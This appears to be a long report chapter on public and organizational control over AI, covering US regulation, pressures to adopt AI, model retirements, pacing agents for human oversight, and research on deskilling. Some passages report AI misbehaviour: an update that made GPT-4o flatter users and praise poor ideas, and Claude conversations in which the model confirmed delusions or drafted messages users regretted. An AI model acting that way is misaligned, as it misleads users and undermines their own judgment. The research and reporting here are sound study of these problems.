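Surveys in the United States find broad support for stricter AI rules. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that 65% of Americans in an early 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 77% said so, as did 53% of Republicans. Rep. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require a guaranteed means of shutdown, and his office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported that requirement.

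The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because few people would oppose an off switch when nobody mentions a drawback, and a sponsor naturally quotes the polls that favor the bill. Questions that include a trade-off are more informative. In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 US adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. A poll that Transformer published in December 2026 likewise found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

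Many people also feel they have little say. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,400 US adults how much control they had over whether AI was used in their lives. About six in ten said not much or none, and 55% wanted more. The survey was done before AI agents were common, so answers today could differ in either direction. It also asked only about people's own lives, and someone might feel free to ignore chatbots but still feel powerless over what AI companies build.

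These surveys show people's preferences on AI, but not how much they care about it compared with prices or health care. The November midterm elections were the first real test of that. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take over in January 2027. Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and that campaign groups funded by the AI industry had done poorly while those favoring safety had done well. A legislator who noticed this would have less reason to fear the industry's money, even if few constituents had voted on AI.

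Public opinion may already have changed the bills. The June draft would have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI, and so would a Senate draft in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk immediately, even though the federal system of private audits would have taken years to build. By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor on which states can build. The change cannot be due to the election alone, since a string of hacking incidents came to light over the same months.

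Passing a bill is much harder than changing one. In September, Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a hoax, and a bill needs either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Companies also lobby. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, is quoted in Common Dreams as saying that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block models. Amodei has since promised to press for much stronger legislation, and he will have a chance to do so in the new Congress. A large majority of Americans have wanted more regulation for at least a year, but Congress has passed almost none.

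### Rules that do not need rewriting

If Congress does pass a law, it will have to last through many generations of models. A numerical threshold in a statute is clear but soon becomes outdated. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As computing gets cheaper, more models exceed that threshold each year, including some far behind the frontier, while a company could use better methods to make a smaller model dangerous. European lawmakers foresaw this and let the Commission change the number without a new law.

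US export controls work similarly. De Mooy notes that for decades officials have published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies know whether the controls cover their products, while the methods of assessment stay secret. She suggests publishing a comparable threshold for AI, such as a level of automated hacking ability. The June executive order instead has the National Security Agency set a classified one. Officials can update a secret threshold as fast as a published one, but a company cannot tell in advance whether its model will exceed it, and the public cannot tell whether officials applied it evenly.

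Flexibility also gives officials more room for abuse. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that if the government helps choose who gets early access, it could use that power against companies in conflict with the administration. A published rule, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would reduce that danger without fixing the threshold forever.

Licensing adapts in another way, by shifting the burden of proof to the company. Under an emergency power, the government must show that a model is dangerous before stopping it, whereas under a licensing law like Schiff's, the company must get approval first. This matters most when tests are inconclusive, as Apollo's were on whether GPT-6 Astra was aligned. With only an emergency power, the government would have had to let Astra go ahead, but a strict licensing agency could have refused approval until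 someone found a better test.

It could also have approved the model anyway. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably judge how dangerous a model will be, so approving models case by case could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to a license that companies can get by passing today's tests. It applies less to an agency that refuses approval when it is uncertain, but such an agency would face enormous pressure to approve models from companies, customers and a president worried about China.

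Licensing could be fast enough to keep up with new models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A 30-day review would take up 40% of that interval, and much of it could overlap with the company's own testing. But the agency would need enough experts to review several companies' models at once, every couple of months. A duty of care, which the September Senate draft included, would need fewer staff and no new thresholds, but courts would mostly apply it after something had gone wrong.

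### What would show that public authority can direct development

The order against Fable 5 shows that a government can stop a release. To direct development, a government would also have to control unreleased models. The best evidence of such control would be a regulator that applied a published rule to a model still in training or internal use, forced the company to change its plans, and then applied the same rule to a competitor. If the company also complied with the rule for its next model, without a new law, the rule would have remained effective for a newer model.

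The European Commission could soon influence how AI is developed as well as how it is sold, if it investigates OpenAI and Anthropic and makes them change how they test agents. If a court decides that the research exemption covers those tests, European voters will have to wait for the law to be amended again.

In the United States, the new Congress could make the SAFE AI Act's oversight rules take effect within months instead of after 18 months. One could judge whether voters influenced this by how legislators who won close races vote on the bill, and whether those who oppose it lose support in 2028. A law passed only after AI companies had agreed on its contents would be poor evidence of public control, unless it also included something they had lobbied against.

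## Whether organizations choose the AI they adopt

In principle, a hospital or a bank can refuse to use AI even if no government limits what AI companies build. But an organization can end up using AI without anyone there having freely decided to. Its rivals may adopt AI first, or its managers may order staff to use it. A supplier may build AI into software the organization already has, or retire the model the organization had chosen.

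### How many organizations use AI

Most firms in the EU and the US were still operating without AI in 2025, according to official statistics. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI that year, up from 13.5% in 2024. The share was 42% in Denmark, about 5% in Romania, and 55% among firms with at least 250 employees. The US Census Bureau found that just under 10% of American firms used AI in August 2025, but it had asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. When it broadened the question later that year to cover any business function, the figure rose to about 17%. Eurostat also found that about 15% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU used generative AI for their jobs in 2025.

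These figures are about a year old, but they fit the view that AI spreads slowly. They also suggest that pressure to adopt varies widely. A small Romanian firm without AI in 2025 was like nearly all its neighbors, while a large Danish firm without it was probably in the minority.

Official surveys of firms can miss AI use that managers don't know about. ABBYY, which sells AI for processing documents, found in 2025 that 41% of business leaders had introduced generative AI partly because employees were already using it. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) quotes a manager at a Canadian healthcare company who admitted uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the security risk. The manager also said that blocking access doesn't work. In such cases employees choose the AI first, and the organization can only decide whether to officially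 approve it.

### When rivals adopt first

IBM, which sells AI software and consulting, surveyed 1,667 senior AI leaders in 33 countries. Of the 100 in Britain, 73% felt their AI plans were at risk of falling behind competitors, according to ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance*. In the survey that included the Canadian manager, run by the research firm Vanson Bourne, 87% of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies said AI projects needed faster approval to stay competitive. The chief executive of Avanade, a consultancy that installs AI for businesses, presented the results.

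Both surveys measured fear of losing to competitors, but neither reported how many firms had lost customers by waiting. If three quarters of the leaders in a country worry about falling behind, many must be worrying about one another. Each may then adopt AI faster because the others did, even if nobody has yet gained much from it.

The US military has made this kind of reasoning official. In a memo of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to arrange a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release." Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed the memo, made this a primary criterion for buying models. A supplier that cannot deliver that fast will find it hard to win a contract, though the rule does not require every unit to switch to each new model within a month.

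Hegseth described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. But the same memo says the United States already leads its adversaries in adopting military AI. A leader has some room to wait, as in the race model, so the 30-day rule looks more like a choice than a necessity. The choice is risky because outside testers may still be evaluating a model a month after its release.

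### When managers order it

In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a baseline expectation. Teams that wanted to hire would first have to show why AI could not do the work, and performance reviews would include questions about AI use. That August, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had given engineers a week to start using AI coding assistants and had fired some who had no good reason for not doing so.

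Armstrong had plenty of choice about whether to order Coinbase's engineers to adopt AI, since no competitor would have overtaken the company if a few of them had started a month late. An order like his is therefore evidence that people direct adoption. But the engineers had little choice, so most of the people who use AI at work may not be the ones directing it.

Even senior technology executives often adopt AI under orders. In an IBM survey of 2,000 of them, described in IT-Online's *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales* (2026), 80% said their chief executive had ordered an AI transformation. Two thirds said their companies held them accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, and 70% said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it.

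Orders to adopt AI also make adoption figures harder to interpret. Under Hegseth's memo, military exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI face a funding review. This gives an officer planning an exercise a reason to include AI whether or not it helps, so a later report that nearly all exercises use AI would be little evidence of its value.

### When a supplier builds it in

Google used to sell its Gemini AI tools to businesses as an optional extra to Workspace, its package of email and office software. In January 2025 it included them in the standard business plans and raised the price. A company could turn many of the features off, but doing so did not restore the old price.

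The same month, Microsoft also added its Copilot assistant to household subscriptions and raised their price. In October 2025 Australia's competition regulator sued the company, alleging that it had led about 2.7 million customers to believe they had to accept Copilot and pay more or cancel, when they could have kept a cheaper plan without it. Microsoft apologized and offered refunds. These customers were households, but a business can also miss an option that its supplier does not mention.

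A business that objects to a new AI feature can switch to other software, but it would have to move its files, retrain its staff and perhaps rebuild its connections to other programs. The OECD warns that suppliers who bundle AI with existing products can make switching harder even as AI models get cheaper. It adds that worries about security could push customers to buy AI and protection from the same large company.

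Many organizations also pay little attention to the AI their suppliers use. In another IBM survey, of more than 3,200 executives in Europe and the Middle East, 54% acknowledged gaps in how their rules cover suppliers' AI, and only 21% continuously monitored its risks, according to IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026). Firms without continuous monitoring could go for some time without noticing that a supplier had added AI to a product or replaced the model inside it.

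### When a supplier retires a model

Most businesses do not have a copy of the AI model they use. Their software sends requests over the internet to the supplier's computers, and when the supplier retires the model, those requests stop working. Suppliers retire models largely because each one takes up computing power and staff time that could go to newer ones.

Anthropic promises business customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. It sometimes gives more. It announced Claude Opus 3's retirement in June 2025 and retired the model in January 2026. In 2025, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice before it shut down a preview of GPT-4.5.

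Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims and draft letters. Before it can move to the replacement, it has to check whether:

- the new model sorts a set of past claims as accurately as the old one
- its answers still come in the format that the insurer's other software expects
- it refuses requests that the old one accepted, or the reverse
- it costs more or takes longer per claim
- staff who know the old model's typical mistakes can spot the new one's

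If the insurer uses the model for 40 tasks and each takes one person three days to check, the checks require 120 days of work. A 60-day notice period has about 42 working days, so three people would have to work on the checks full time. By the time they finish, the supplier may have released another model.

A new model can be better than the one it replaces and still break software built around the old one. In 2023 the computer scientists Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around the code. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that this was a change in behavior and did not mean the model had become worse at programming. But if a firm's software could handle only plain code, most requests that had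 worked before would have failed.

### Different behavior under the same name

That comparison involved two versions of a model with the same name. Suppliers often use a general name for whichever version is current and dated names for versions that stay fixed. A business that uses a dated name can keep that version until the supplier retires it, but people who chat with the model in an app usually cannot put off the change.

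In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model excessively flattering, and it praised poor ideas and encouraged people's anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. It later explained that the model had done well in its standard tests and in a trial with some users, although a few expert testers had felt it was slightly off. Hundreds of millions of people had received a model with a noticeably different character under the same name.

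### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others treated it as a companion and found GPT-5 cold. Within a day, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and he soon did. He called the sudden removal a mistake and said OpenAI would give plenty of notice if it ever retired the model.

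On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on any given day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Developers who used the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o in their own software got about three months' notice.

The 0.1% figure gives OpenAI a reasonable case for retiring GPT-4o, since a company cannot run every old model forever. But it understates how many people wanted the model. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers and had made a newer model the default, so most users could not choose it and the rest had to look for it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so even 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people.

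The August protest shows that customers can reverse a supplier's decision when enough of them object at once. Six months later, most people were used to the newer models, and the remaining users no longer had that power. A business that depends on a model few others use is in a similar position.

Anthropic made a broader promise in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had released to the public for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview each model about its preferences before retiring it. It has also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users of its app since retiring it. The company could bring back a preserved model if retiring it turned out to be a mistake. But preservation does not entitle customers to keep using the model, so the insurer would still have to move its 40 tasks.

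### Companies that say they are moving too fast

Two 2026 surveys have been widely used as evidence that American companies are adopting AI faster than they can control it. IT Brew's *The industry wants AI to slow down* cites both. In one, six in ten US companies said they were adopting AI faster than they could govern it. In the other, 47% of US AI leaders said their organization had bypassed its own governance process for urgent deployments.

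The six-in-ten figure comes from a survey that Opinium Research ran for ABBYY in July and August. It covered 1,200 senior managers in six countries, at businesses with at least 100 employees. In ABBYY's own summary, however, 60% of US businesses said that AI was "adapting faster than they can govern it," compared with 54% across all six countries. That could mean that the technology changes too fast, rather than that businesses adopt it too fast. 90% of the American managers also said they had adequate systems for auditing AI, so some must have thought their controls both adequate and too slow.

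The 47% comes from EY, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on AI risk and assurance (independent checks on a company's systems). *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Even if EY had picked them at random, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. EY also asked whether the company had ever bypassed its process, so one rushed project in two years would count.

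Still, executives have little reason to invent an embarrassing fact about their own company, so the true figure could well be higher. In the same survey, 98% of companies had a formal AI policy, but 26% could not detect unauthorized AI agents in their systems, so a written policy is weak evidence of control. EY also found that when companies put AI projects through a formal assurance review, 92% discovered problems, and the reviews went on to change decisions. That is encouraging, but EY sells assurance services and has a commercial interest in the finding.

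A company that bypasses its own process may have chosen to do so. Somebody decided that the deployment was urgent, and the survey does not show whether the pressure came from a rival, a customer or an impatient executive. EY (2026) polled 500 leaders at US technology companies in February and found that 85% of their organizations put speed to market ahead of exhaustive checks. Many of these organizations seem to have chosen speed as a general strategy before any particular emergency arose.

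### Organizations that hold back

Other surveys suggest that organizations often do hold back from adopting AI. In IBM's survey of European and Middle Eastern executives, a third said that when AI develops faster than their rules, they delay deployment entirely until the rules are ready, while 56% proceed within agreed risk limits. EY (2026) reported in July that 18% of senior leaders had planned a year earlier to commit at least half of their budget to AI by then, but only 3% had done so.

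Organizations also reverse decisions to adopt AI. Cloudera, which sells data management software, commissioned a September survey of 1,500 IT leaders. According to ITWeb's *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink*, 98% had withdrawn an AI deployment because of errors or unexpected behavior. With a share that high, many of the withdrawn deployments were probably small trials. Only 28% of respondents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa said AI was advancing faster than their controls, about half the share ABBYY found with a similar question. The surveys differ in countries and wording, but a gap this large is a good reason not to rely on either figure alone.

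Stopping an AI system is easier than returning to an earlier version. EY (2026) found in December that 65% of 1,754 business and government leaders could immediately halt an AI agent or revoke its access. In ABBYY's survey, 35% of organizations had a way to roll an AI system back to a previous version.

An organization can protect itself by using several suppliers. IBM found that organizations that had kept their models replaceable from early on reported a 10% higher return on their AI spending in 2025. Well-run companies may be better at both, so this does not prove that replaceable models cause higher returns. Adding this flexibility later can be expensive. In Cloudera's survey, 58% of respondents said that moving work between cloud services and their own computers had required costly redesigns.

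The US government has used its size to demand terms that a small company probably could not get from OpenAI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, directs national security agencies to buy models from several suppliers. They must also ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would seem to rule out both sudden retirements and unannounced updates. Combined with the 30-day rule, it means the military wants new models quickly but wants to decide for itself when to retire the old ones.

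A small company can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. OpenAI released two, called gpt-oss, two days before it withdrew GPT-4o. No supplier can retire or alter a copy on the customer's own computers. But the customer has to pay for those computers, employ people who can run them, and deal with any security flaws. The best open-weight models are also some months behind the best that companies sell as a service. This lag may not matter for sorting insurance claims, but a firm that defends against hackers might need the newest model.

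### Setting the points where agents must wait

An organization that has adopted AI can still decide how fast the AI works. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. Deliberate pacing means adjusting when and how agents proceed so that people have a real opportunity to oversee them. The paper distinguishes speed, which is how much software a team produces in a given time, from pace, which is how that speed is spread over time.

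Suppose an agent is building a program and chooses an outside software library to handle payments. If it continues, it will write components and tests that rely on that library. A developer who reviews the finished work and dislikes the choice must either accept it or have much of the program rebuilt. If the agent had stopped after choosing, the developer could have changed the library in a few minutes. But an agent that stopped at every choice would waste the developer's time, and one that stopped too early might not yet know what the developer needs to be told.

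A team could decide where to put the stops with a rough calculation. A pause is worthwhile when

*p* × *R* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the reviewer would change the decision, *R* is the rework that catching it now would save, and *C* is the cost of the pause. If there is a 20% chance that the developer would reject the payment library, and replacing it later would take 40 hours, then a pause saves eight hours on average. It is clearly worth an hour of the developer's time. If the agent is choosing the color of a button, it should carry on. When a new model replaces the old one, nobody yet knows *p*, so it would make sense to add stops at first and remove them as the team learns.

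Reichel and colleagues based their proposal on a review of 20 sources about slowing down in software development, 12 of them from outside academic publishing. Most of the sources assume that people write the code and think as they write, which no longer holds when agents write it. Reichel and colleagues have not yet tested whether planned pauses improve oversight, and they accept that monitoring agents as they work, or reviewing them afterward, will sometimes be good enough.

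One engineer's experience suggests why frequent pauses may be impractical. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) follows one of its authors, a software engineering professor who spent 12 weeks directing agents to build a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. The project recorded 18,662 changes to its files, about 222 a day. Reviewing each one for five minutes would have taken more than 18 hours a day. The professor instead looked for recurring kinds of failure and turned each into an automatic check or a design change that constrained the agents from then on.

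This is a single case with an expert in charge, so it cannot show how well the method would work elsewhere. Automatic checks catch mistakes that someone has already seen, while a pause gives a person a chance to notice new ones. The pressure to adopt AI came from a law unrelated to AI, which set a federal deadline for accessible documents. The professor used agents because the deadline was approaching and the researchers judged that writing the system by hand would take too long.

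### Telling choice from compulsion

Asking executives whether they chose to adopt AI would not settle much. Someone who gave in to pressure may call it a strategy, and someone who wanted AI all along may blame the competition. It is more useful to look at what happens to those who refuse:

| How AI arrives | What would suggest a choice | What would suggest compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals adopt first | Similar firms that wait keep their customers | Firms that wait lose business and then adopt anyway |
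| Managers order it | Staff can show that AI does a task badly and stop using it | Staff must use it whatever the results |
| A supplier builds it in | Customers can buy the same software without AI | Refusing AI means giving up the software |
| A supplier retires a model | Customers can keep the old model or change suppliers in time | Customers can only accept the same supplier's replacement |

By these standards, much of the adoption in 2025 and 2026 looks like someone's choice, because most firms in the official statistics had not adopted AI and those that had could often stop using it. Employees ordered to use AI and customers whose model was retired had the least choice. Firms could also have less choice over time, as they lose the staff who could do the work without AI.

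An organization can check whether it chooses the AI it adopts. Neely suggests that managers ask when a review last changed a decision to deploy AI, since an answer of "never" means that nobody has tested the process. A firm could also move one task to another supplier's model for a week and record the cost of switching. Statistics offices could survey firms across the economy to find out how many stopped using AI in the past year and what happened to them afterward.

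## Whether relying on AI weakens people's own judgment

An organization can go back to working without AI only if enough of its people still know how to do the work. People also need that knowledge to notice when an AI system is wrong. Researchers have begun to test what using AI does to people's own abilities, but words such as "deskilling" and "dependence" can cover four different things. Suppose a nurse uses software to work out drug doses:

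| What happens | How it looks for the nurse | How researchers could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over a task | Lets the software calculate doses but could still do it | Count how often people use the software |
| Losing a skill | Used to calculate accurately and no longer can | Test the same people without AI before and after |
| Never acquiring a skill | Trained with the software and never learned to calculate | Compare people who trained with and without AI |
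| Accepting an answer against better evidence | Sees that a child's dose looks ten times too high but gives it anyway | Give people wrong advice when they have the evidence to reject it |

Handing a task to AI does no harm by itself. If software is right 99% of the time and a nurse 95%, the nurse will make fewer mistakes by always following the software. But following it is a problem when the nurse knows something the software doesn't, such as an allergy the patient mentioned that morning. Following the software in such a case is automation bias, which *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes as deferring to AI even when one's own judgment is more accurate.

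### Doctors working without AI after getting used to it

The best-known evidence that people lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centers that had introduced such software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the study compared only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after.

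That is a large drop in a short time, and missed adenomas can become cancers. But nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so the patients whom doctors examined without AI in the later months may have had fewer adenomas. The size of the drop is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill among doctors after a period of using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9%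 before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterward. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from before to after in either group.

The two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may still have known how to recognize an adenoma, but looked less carefully without AI because they had got used to software directing their eyes. That would be easier to fix than a lost skill, though just as bad for the patient.

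The Norwegian trial is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. For experienced doctors, its confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so it does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Those doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may hardly have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors benefited from AI, but they gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

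### Learning with AI

The evidence that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because researchers can assign learners at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in fall 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practiced with ordinary GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI.

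KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with ordinary GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without AI. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems correctly and did about as well on the test as those who had practiced without AI. Knowledge at Wharton adds that students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned. Students who don't notice the problem have no reason to practice more. The experiment took place in one school, used a model that is now very old, and did not follow the students for years.

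*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several processes at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the group that had used the assistant scored about 4 points lower. That group had finished the tasks only slightly faster, and the difference in speed could have been due to chance.

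More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, so experience did not protect people who were learning something new. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work, nevertheless describes the participants as mostly junior. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI probably learned to find errors by running into more of them and having to fix them.

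How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| How programmers used the assistant | Number | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
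| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious programmers who would have learned more anyway. The quiz also came right after the task. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a study with 55 participants that included a second test after 48 hours. On a quiz about their own work, those who had worked without AI first scored 53%, against 41% for those who had used it, and the gap was the same on the second test. The AI users had learned less to begin with and did not forget faster. On one task, those without AI had also worked nearly twice as long, which may explain some of the difference.

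### The newest experiments disagree

Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 American adults for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). One group solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost it without warning and had to solve three more alone. The other group worked alone throughout.

| Experiment | Solved afterward, AI group | Solved afterward, no-AI group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no-AI group |
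|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The improved fractions experiment is more reliable than the original. Liu and colleagues originally excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants could pass that check by copying the AI's answers. After they fixed this, the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

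Adults can't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. More likely, the AI group had less practice that day and was less willing to make an effort, especially since pay did not depend on correct answers. In the improved experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who had ignored the AI solved 89%. The people who ignored the AI did far better than the group that never had it, although both had worked without help. They must therefore have been more able or more motivated, and the same could be true of those who asked for hints.

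*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same weakness. People who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without help, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. But people who find puzzles hard are also more likely to ask for help.

Other researchers have found no harm, or a gain. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a framework for studying how people check claims with AI, cites a 2024 study in which AI helped people while it was available and had no detectable effect on their skill afterward. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which participants diagnosed the cause of a problem. Less educated participants who had used AI did modestly better on follow-up questions without it. The questions were about the same problem and came right afterward,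 so these participants may have remembered what the AI told them without being able to solve a new problem.

Tutoring has produced clearer gains. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that students made equivalent gains with AI and human tutors on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), students in Britain who used an AI tutoring platform to revise for GCSE science exams scored 13.95 marks on average, against 11.39 for those who revised as usual. About 31% of students dropped out before the final test, more of them from the group without the tutor, so the true gain could differ.

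These results are compatible with the Turkish one, because a tutor gives students more practice or better explanations, while an assistant that supplies answers takes practice away. Both can run on the same model, so asking whether AI in general helps or harms learning makes little sense.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

People also ask AI what to believe, whom to blame and what to say to a partner, and a quiz cannot measure how this affects them. *Who's in Charge?*, by two Anthropic employees and two outside researchers, examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might ask an AI to draft a public comment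 and submit it without noticing that it supports the developer. This person has not lost the ability to write a comment, but the one they submitted does not express their values.

The researchers used Claude models to analyze the conversations rather than reading them themselves. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation counted as severe if, for instance, the AI confirmed a delusion about a government plot, or the user handed over decisions in many parts of life. The larger model also rated conditions that might make harm more likely, such as a user being in crisis or treating the AI as an authority. Finally, it summarized groups of similar conversations.

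Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

The rates are uncertain because the model can make mistakes. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would make up about 0.05% of conversations, two thirds of the highest severe rate. But the small model also filtered out roughly a tenth of the conversations that should have counted, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

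A conversation can also have the potential for harm without causing any. Every doctor's appointment has this potential, because doctors strongly influence what patients believe about their health and which drugs they can get, but most patients are better off for going. The study found signs of actual harm in fewer conversations. In 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some acted on them, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that seemed to go against their values. Some regretted sending a message the AI wrote, saying things like "it wasn't me." These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may not go back and tell the AI. The study also looked at one conversation at a time, so it could not track what happened to users afterward.

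Users tended to like the conversations that worried the researchers. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had come to believe something false. Ratings fell well below average only when users had acted on the AI's advice in ways they seemed to regret. A company that trained its models only to please users could make this problem worse without seeing complaints. But when the researchers tested one of the scoring models used in training, they found that it did little to encourage or discourage such responses.

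### From one person's skill to everyone's control

Shen and Tamkin worry that programmers who learn less will be worse at supervising AI. The group that used AI in their study fell furthest behind at finding errors, which is what people need to do when they review code written by an AI agent. If this happened in every profession, people could formally approve the work of AI systems without being able to judge it.

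Societies rely on many skills that most people lack. Few airline passengers could land a plane, but that does not mean they have lost control of aviation. *Who's in Charge?* argues that losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining GPS does not disempower anyone. Losing a skill disempowers people only when they need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values.

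Sharing out skills in this way is safe when some people keep the skill, others can tell who those people are, and those people have the authority to act on what they find. When a plane crashes, everyone can see that something has gone wrong, and investigators who did not build the plane can find out why. The US Navy needed some sailors, though not all, to know how to navigate by the stars. It largely stopped teaching officers to do this, then brought the training back about a decade later, partly because an enemy could attack GPS.

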